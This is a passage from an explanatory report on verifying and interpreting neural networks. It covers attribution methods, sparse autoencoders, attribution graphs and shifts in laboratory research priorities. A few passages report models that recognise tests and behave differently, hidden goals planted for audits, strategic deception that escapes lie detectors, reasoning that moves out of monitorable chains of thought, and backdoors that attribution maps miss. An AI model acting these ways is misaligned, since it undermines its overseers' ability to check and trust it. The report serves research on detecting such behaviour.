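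Depth makes this worse. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by a factor *K*, the bound on the error after that layer is *K* times the previous bound plus whatever new error the layer introduces. With *K* = 3, the proof can't rule out that an error in the first layer grows more than 500,000-fold over the next twelve layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method for building such proofs automatically, rather than by hand for each model, and tests it on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. Because error bounds compound in this way, the method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of a certain type but none for the model as a whole.

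Other work from 2026 gets closer to realistic language models by making narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. To do this, the researchers removed some of the model's standard operations and replaced selected attention components with short programs. The result covers only 1,280 listed prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about single inputs to small neighbourhoods around them, but its only demonstration across several layers uses an artificial transformer with at most four layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that research deriving guarantees from circuits still uses small models because the proof techniques are hard to scale.

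Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst. That might produce useful figures for much larger models, but the figures would no longer be guarantees. An attacker who can search for an input on which the errors add up could exploit it.

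## Finding which parts of the input drove a decision

Nobody can yet write a short and accurate account of everything a large network does, so most explanation methods take a single output and estimate how much each part of the input contributed to it. This is called feature attribution. In the forecasting example, it would give the analyst a score for each input behind the 90% figure, such as the vehicle tracks and the date. For a photograph, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

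Every such score compares the model's output with and without some part of the input. To measure how much snow contributed to a "wolf" label, for example, someone has to decide what the photograph would look like without the snow. Three widely used methods make this comparison in different ways.

### Integrated gradients

The obvious way to measure a pixel's influence on the output is to change the pixel slightly and see how much the output changes. The gradient measures this for every pixel at once, but it fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, *x*. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though only *x* could have raised the output.

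Their solution starts from a baseline input *x*′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *F* is the network's output, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the tiny network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is a half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the inputs' scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and a user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with this difference.

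The choice of baseline affects the result. Because the formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network relies heavily on it.

The method has exposed faults in neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

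### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a framework that divides a model's output among its inputs in the same way.

A hypothetical wolf classifier responds to two features, snow in the background and pointed ears. Its output is 0.1 with neither, 0.7 with snow only, 0.2 with ears only and 0.9 with both. Adding the snow first raises the output by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7. Adding it after the ears raises the output by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, so snow gets 0.65. The ears add 0.1 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so they get 0.15. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

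With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only one has certain desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the right total.

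Each extra feature doubles the number of groups. Two features form four groups and twenty form about a million, so for photographs the software samples groups or hides whole blocks of pixels. It also has to replace absent features, often with values from other examples. This can produce a picture unlike anything in the network's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts the scores.

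### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the classifier as a black box and fit a much simpler model, a surrogate, to its behaviour around one input. They call the method LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain a photograph's label, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The coefficients of that model are the scores. The fit minimises

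Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for an altered copy *z*, and *g*(*z*′) is the surrogate's prediction from the list *z*′ of visible patches. The weight *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, so that copies close to the original count most. The user also limits how many patches can have a score, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

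If the classifier behaves erratically even among close copies of an image, no linear surrogate will fit it well, but the software can measure and report the misfit. The explanation can also only list patches, so it can't reveal that a classifier relies on a property of the whole picture, such as the sepia tone of photographs it labels "retro".

To check LIME against known answers, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used.

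### Huskies, wolves and fish

The same researchers ran an experiment that has become a favourite example in the field. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs they had picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

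Twenty-seven graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

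| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect was large, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some of the students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also very easy to see.

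PNNL's *Decoding the "Black Box" of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) retells the experiment as an accident in which most of the huskies happened to be indoors and most of the wolves outdoors, and scientists discovered the problem when the program failed on new photographs. In the published experiment, the researchers had introduced the snow deliberately. The experiment is therefore evidence that explanations help people see a planted shortcut, but not that they uncover shortcuts nobody suspected.

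A less famous case from the same paper is better evidence for that. A classifier sorted messages from online newsgroups into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the held-out messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the websites.

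The fish classifiers that responded to hands and water are harder to fix than the previous two examples. People often hold fish in photographs, so hands are evidence of a fish, but not enough to identify a trout. Jessica Inman says GTRI is working on a way to dampen such features, which would keep some of their influence "without allowing them to be red herrings". A heat map centred on the fisherman's hands would be a good reason to crop them out and run the program again.

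Tom Grimes, who works on nuclear nonproliferation at PNNL, wants to get a network to use the right aspects of the data and then verify that it has done so. Attribution scores can help with verification only if they depend on what the network has learned.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned about birds, so a map that explained why the trained network recognised a bird should change completely.

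Plain gradients passed this test, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions using one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. The first computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and the second combines it with GradCAM. Their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and needs no training.

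With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. The formula multiplies by the input, so the shape of the input appears in the map regardless of what the network does. An analyst who judges a map by whether it highlights the bird would therefore have approved of a map from a network that could not recognise birds.

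In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing general about which pictures go with which labels, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, and the digits remained visible in maps from integrated gradients.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the pictures used, which complicates the verdict on guided backpropagation. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for networks with random weights. A failed check is therefore a reason to doubt a method on a particular task, but it does not prove that the method is useless everywhere. Passing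 is weaker evidence than failing, because a map can change with the weights and be wrong both times.

### What the scores cannot distinguish

Some of the trouble is mathematical. Suppose two wolf classifiers respond only to how much of the frame is snow. Both output 0.1 for no snow and 0.8 for the photograph in question, which is 40% snow. More snow would raise the first classifier's output but lower the second's, which peaks at 30% snow. Completeness requires a snow score of 0.7 in both cases, because no other feature affects the output. A user therefore can't learn from the score whether more snow would raise the output.

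Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised this argument. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The scores are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, the score for each input depends only on that input's own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about.
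- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to include functions made of straight-line pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.

Under these conditions, no rule for inferring the model's behaviour near the input from the scores can beat a coin toss in the worst case over the class. The rule's true-positive and true-negative rates then add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof relies on the fact that changing the model between the neighbourhood of the input and the baseline can always produce any desired score without affecting the model's behaviour near the input.

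The worst case over all possible networks may not describe the networks that training produces, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores showed which direction to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

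The image result is less damning than it sounds, because the "features" were single pixels and an analyst wants to know about the snow as a whole. But the theorem also applies to groups of features, so using larger patches does not restore the guarantee.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about a model, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the output can change no faster than the input, about five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. Doing the same for ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, this method works for testing a suspicion about a watermark or a date, but not for searching through every pixel.

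### Why methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists reported meeting conflicting explanations in their everyday work. None of the methods need have made a mistake. The four outputs of the two-feature wolf classifier are enough to produce four different sets of scores:

| Comparison | Snow | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from the full photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 |
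| Add the feature to a photograph with neither | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| LIME, if a copy counts half with one feature hidden and a tenth with both hidden | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Here the methods all rank snow as more important, but they can also give different answers about whether one input matters more than another. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of zero and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

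Retraining can change the scores too. If every snowy photograph also has a pale sky, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on the snow, and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies on the sky. A faithful ranking of the features would differ between the two classifiers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no method can rank every pair of features, be faithful to each model and give stable rankings across equally good models. An explanation of last month's model may therefore not apply to this month's, even if their accuracy is identical.

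### Attribution for language models

Language models make the comparison harder. Deleting words from a prompt leaves broken sentences that the model may never have seen the like of, so the output could change because the sentences are broken rather than because the deleted words mattered. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that no method of this kind can be guaranteed to work on a standard model, because its training doesn't give the absence of a word a definite meaning. They work for Guide Labs, which builds models designed to avoid this problem, but others have found a similar weakness.

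Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested attribution methods on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Researchers usually judge the word scores from these methods in two ways: removing the high-scoring words should change the output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. An earlier version of this test kept each word with a probability equal to its score, which favoured methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores did better on this test than integrated gradients, but they kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients.

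Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. Most methods then beat random scores only when more than about half the words remained. In the removal test, integrated gradients tied with random scores on one of the two models, averaged over five datasets. Huang and Chan's own method did best in the removal test, but no method was clearly best in the test that kept words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or the methods rank the top words wrongly. Either way, the result is awkward for analysts, who need an explanation that picks out a few words rather than half the document.

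A language model can also draw on what it memorised in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the highest-scoring sentences often had a limited effect, because models can write plausible text from memory. If a model has memorised a fact about a well-known person that also appears in the prompt, deleting it from the prompt may not change the output, even if the model was using the prompt as its source.

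Applying the same methods inside the model does not obviously help. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 of a language model's internal features (patterns of activations that correspond to something a person can name), then changed each feature and measured the effect. The scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not reliably predict its direction.

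The results are better when researchers know what they are looking for. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted a shortcut in film reviews by making certain actors' names predict the verdict. Intervening on parts of the model showed that some attention components in its later layers detected the names and changed the prediction. Scores based on those components separated the planted names from other words better than standard attribution methods did. Planting a shortcut gives researchers a known answer to check against, which most tests of attribution lack, though real shortcuts may be less clear-cut than a name.

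There is still no agreed way to tell whether an explanation of a language model is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem because researchers have to use indirect measures, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

### From a map to a claim

An attribution map supports a claim about only one output of one trained model, relative to a stated baseline. For the wolf photograph, snow accounts for 0.65 of the 0.8 rise in the output, averaged over the two orders of adding the features. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show what the classifier will do with another photograph.

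The map is more useful as a guide to what to test. Someone who sees high scores on the snow can replace it with grass and run the classifier again. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.2, they have shown that the snow matters in this photograph without relying on any theory of attribution. If they then put snow behind about 600 representative huskies and find no errors, they can claim, by the 3/*p* rule, that snow makes the classifier mislabel at most one husky in 200. The evidence for that rate comes entirely from the 600 runs, and the map only suggested testing snow. Similarly, the analyst with the 90% forecast could change the date on the reports from April to November and see whether the estimate drops.

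A low score supports much weaker conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. But a feature that affects the output can still score zero, because its effects in different circumstances can cancel out. A positive score also does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output.

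Attribution gives little protection against an adversary. A backdoor's trigger gets no score on an input that doesn't contain it, so a team could examine thousands of attribution maps for ordinary photographs without seeing any sign of the backdoor. Adebayo and colleagues also point to attacks that manipulate the maps.

Even an accurate map shows only where in the input the evidence lay. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address how the inputs interact or what logic the network applies to them. To find that out, researchers have to examine the calculation between input and output.

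## Tracing the computation inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations a network performs between its input and its output. Researchers look for the internal features a model uses, work out how those features affect one another, and then change some of them to see whether the output changes as expected. An attribution map for the forecasting model might give high scores to both the satellite pictures and the date without showing how the model used them. Tracing the computation could show whether the model detected a fuel convoy in the pictures and raised its estimate as a result, or would have estimated 90% in any April.

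### Why one neuron responds to several things

The obvious place to start is the single neuron, a node in one of the network's layers. Some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Others are hard to interpret, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they seem to have several unrelated functions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes them as a significant barrier for the first project to reverse engineer that network, because nobody could trace a calculation through neurons they could not interpret.

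The usual explanation is superposition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute it to models having to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives the example of two neurons that represent five concepts between them.

A graph with neuron A's activation on the horizontal axis and neuron B's on the vertical axis shows how this can work. Each pair of activations is a point on the graph. The network gives each of the five concepts its own direction from the centre, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. The next layer detects a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If the only concept present is the one that points along A's axis, with a strength of 1, the measurement is 1 for that concept, 0.31 for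 its two neighbours (the cosine of 72 degrees) and negative for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly picks out that concept. Three of the five concepts make neuron A positive, so anyone who looked at A alone would call it polysemantic.

The scheme fails when two concepts that are not neighbours are both present. The measurement is then only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the absent concept between them. With the same threshold, the next layer would detect the absent concept and miss the two that are present. This error will be rare if the two concepts hardly ever occur together, as with Hebrew text and nutrition labels. If real models do store concepts this way, testers have a reason to try unusual combinations, which a sample of ordinary inputs will rarely contain.

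### Splitting activations into internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes the list of activations *x* from one layer, converts it into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from *z*:

*z* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise the loss

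|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on using features at all, and *λ* sets how much error the software will accept in return for a shorter list. Each column of *W*₂ holds the pattern of activations that belongs to one feature. The software keeps these columns at a fixed length, since it could otherwise evade the penalty by halving every *z* and doubling every column. (Later variants limit the number of active features in other ways.)

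The penalty steers the autoencoder towards concepts. In the pentagon, the concept 72 degrees from A's axis produces activations of 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder whose features copied the two neurons would incur a penalty of 1.26*λ* for this point. One with a feature pointing in the concept's direction would rebuild the same activations with a penalty of only *λ*.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, web requests and Hebrew. Most of these features could not be found by looking at any single neuron. An evaluator who did not know which were which rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons. By mid-2024, researchers had applied autoencoders to models with billions of weights.

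A person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, and the label may be wrong or too simple. Barez and colleagues also list faults in the features themselves. Some never activate, and some duplicate each other. A general feature may split into narrower ones, or fail to activate on cases that a narrower one covers. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting weights may not find the same features. This complicates assurance, because the statement "this model contains a feature for deception" is then partly about the autoencoder.

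Models also produce far too many activations to read. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or word choice. Its researchers tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before splitting them into features. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest features from the ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is more useful to someone looking for failures. But the averaged features were less specific. A judge model could use them to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary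 ones.

### Changing an activation to see whether it matters

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. For example, the forecasting model might represent the month in its activations without using it, even though a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) could detect it. To test whether a feature affects the answer, researchers run the model on an input, stop the calculation at a chosen layer, overwrite some of the activations, and let the rest of the calculation continue.

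The simplest intervention is to suppress a feature by setting it to zero or below. If the estimate falls from 90% to 20% when the researchers suppress "April", the month affected the estimate. Patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another input. The researchers could run the model on the same reports dated November, record the activations for the month, and insert them into the April run. Patching tests one step of the calculation, whereas changing the date in the prompt tests everything that depends on the date at once.

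A small effect is hard to interpret. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, so the output barely changes even though the model normally relies on the disabled component. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) names this self-repair as one obstacle to clean results from such experiments. A large effect can also mislead, since the overwritten activations may be a combination that the model never produces by itself. Attribution methods have the same problem when they grey out patches of the input.

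### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used these techniques to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, and the output would be the same in both cases.

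To tell the difference, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one token, or text fragment, of the answer. They first built a replacement model using a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike the related sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder learns to reproduce what a network's neurons do with their input, so its features can stand in for the neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

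The replacement doesn't match the original model exactly, so on every prompt the researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention pattern (how much the model draws on each earlier token at each point) and hold it fixed. With these parts fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The graph shows each feature as a node and each influence as an arrow. The researchers then remove everything that contributes little to the answer and manually group features with related meanings.

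For the Dallas prompt, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The researchers also found signs of a more direct association between Dallas and Austin, so the model seems to have used both two-step reasoning and memory at the same time.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers checked them against the real one by setting groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

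The researchers then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. The resulting graph had the same shape, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they went back to the original Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers used the same method to find that the model can plan rhymes in poems. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. Someone monitoring only the text could not have seen the plan at that point. The researchers found features for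 planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their tools had missed the plan.

### How good is the Dallas explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs a standard way to evaluate claims like these, and they propose a common framework. They include necessity and sufficiency among the basic concepts of causal inference, and the Dallas experiments are relevant to both.

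A component is necessary for an answer if the model does not give that answer without it. The "Dallas" features meet this test, since the model stopped saying "Austin" when the researchers suppressed them. But the researchers suppressed the features by forcing them to negative values, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. The experiment shows that the answer depends on these features, but it is weaker evidence of how much removing them alone would affect the model.

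A component is sufficient if activating it, with everything else left alone, produces the answer. The swap to California tests this and is the best evidence in the study. Many kinds of damage would stop a network from producing "Austin", but most would yield nonsense. Getting the capital of the substituted state is much harder to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The result has limits, because some other swaps, in which the substitute was not a US state, had to be applied more strongly before the output changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

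The explanation is far from complete. It takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on "Dallas" and "capital" when choosing the next token. It also omits weaker influences. The error nodes represent whatever the transcoder got wrong, which makes it possible to measure the gap at each step. If "say Austin" received a total push of 8, with 6 from labelled features and 2 from error nodes, a quarter of the push would be unexplained. This share varies between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms" in the model as a whole.

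Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. When the researchers change a feature, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Only the later effects can show that the graph is wrong. An indirect path in the graph may not exist in the real model, which Lindsey and colleagues call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

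The largest weakness for assurance is that tracing one prompt reveals little about others. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. To claim that the model goes through the state in at least 199 of every 200 questions of this type, a team would need about 600 questions on which the two-step account holds up. If a quarter of prompts yield a readable graph, the team would have to try about 2,400. Even then, the 3/*p* rule would not apply, because the 600 would include only questions that suited the tool.

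The explanation does make a prediction that is much easier to check. A model that has only memorised "Dallas" with "Austin" should fail on a small town that rarely appears near the name of its state capital, while a model that looks up the state first should succeed if it knows which state the town is in. A team can use the graph to decide what to test, then measure the failure rate for small towns with ordinary prompts.

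### DeepMind and Anthropic change their priorities

Researchers hoped eventually to trace the computation of a whole model, as the Dallas graph does for one answer, but this is no longer the main aim at two of the leading laboratories.

Google DeepMind was the first to change course. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on its mechanistic interpretability team announced that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. They were disappointed with progress on complete reverse engineering, including their own. They think sparse autoencoders still leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away".

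The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but zero error was unrealistic, and nobody could tell what a smaller error meant for an autoencoder's usefulness. The team learned more by testing the features on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with inputs unlike its training data, but this mostly proved false. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They also failed to beat a much simpler method, based on one pair of contrasting prompts, at stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it recognised a test.

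Autoencoders were more useful when researchers had no hypothesis. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to help find a goal that others had hidden in a model. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority, concluding that they are powerful for discovering the unexpected but that building a dataset is better for answering a specific question.

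It replaces the old scores with "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. This seems a sounder basis for assurance, because success means that the second group learned a checkable fact about the model. Nanda and colleagues warn that proxies can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

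They do not rule out that complete reverse engineering would succeed with more time. But the task has become harder as language models have started to work as agents, with long chains of thought, calls to other software and many rounds of interaction. A Dallas graph explains the choice of one token, and an agent may produce many thousands in a single task. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

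Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs to explain misbehaviour by its own models. Another is the worry that more capable models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make their chains of thought less useful for monitoring.

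One of Anthropic's newer tools describes activations in ordinary text instead of using a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. The descriptions can mention things only implicit in a conversation, such as the user's occupation, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they showed that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

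A paragraph of English is much easier to read than thousands of feature activations, and easier to believe, but the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Two copies of the same model could in principle settle on wording that lets the second copy rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods, and anyone using such a description as evidence in an assurance case would have to do the same.

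### Are the neurons legible after all?

In October 2026, between the two announcements, Nick Cammarata argued that the pessimists had misread the evidence. Cammarata helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup. Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes that neurons are already interpretable, so researchers can study a network directly instead of training an autoencoder to untangle it.

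Much of the case for superposition rests on the InceptionV1 network, because almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and found that 99–100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars rather than particular kinds, instead of combining unrelated concepts as superposition predicts.

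Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced superposition to the field, which comes from a 2020 paper Cammarata co-wrote. In that example, a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and the other authors interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires. The neuron for cats and cars turns out to respond to a V shape they share.

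For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can play different roles. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Models and tools have since improved, but the new figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and expanded to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which Cammarata counts as generalisation rather than a mix of unrelated jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on the threshold for weak activations, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

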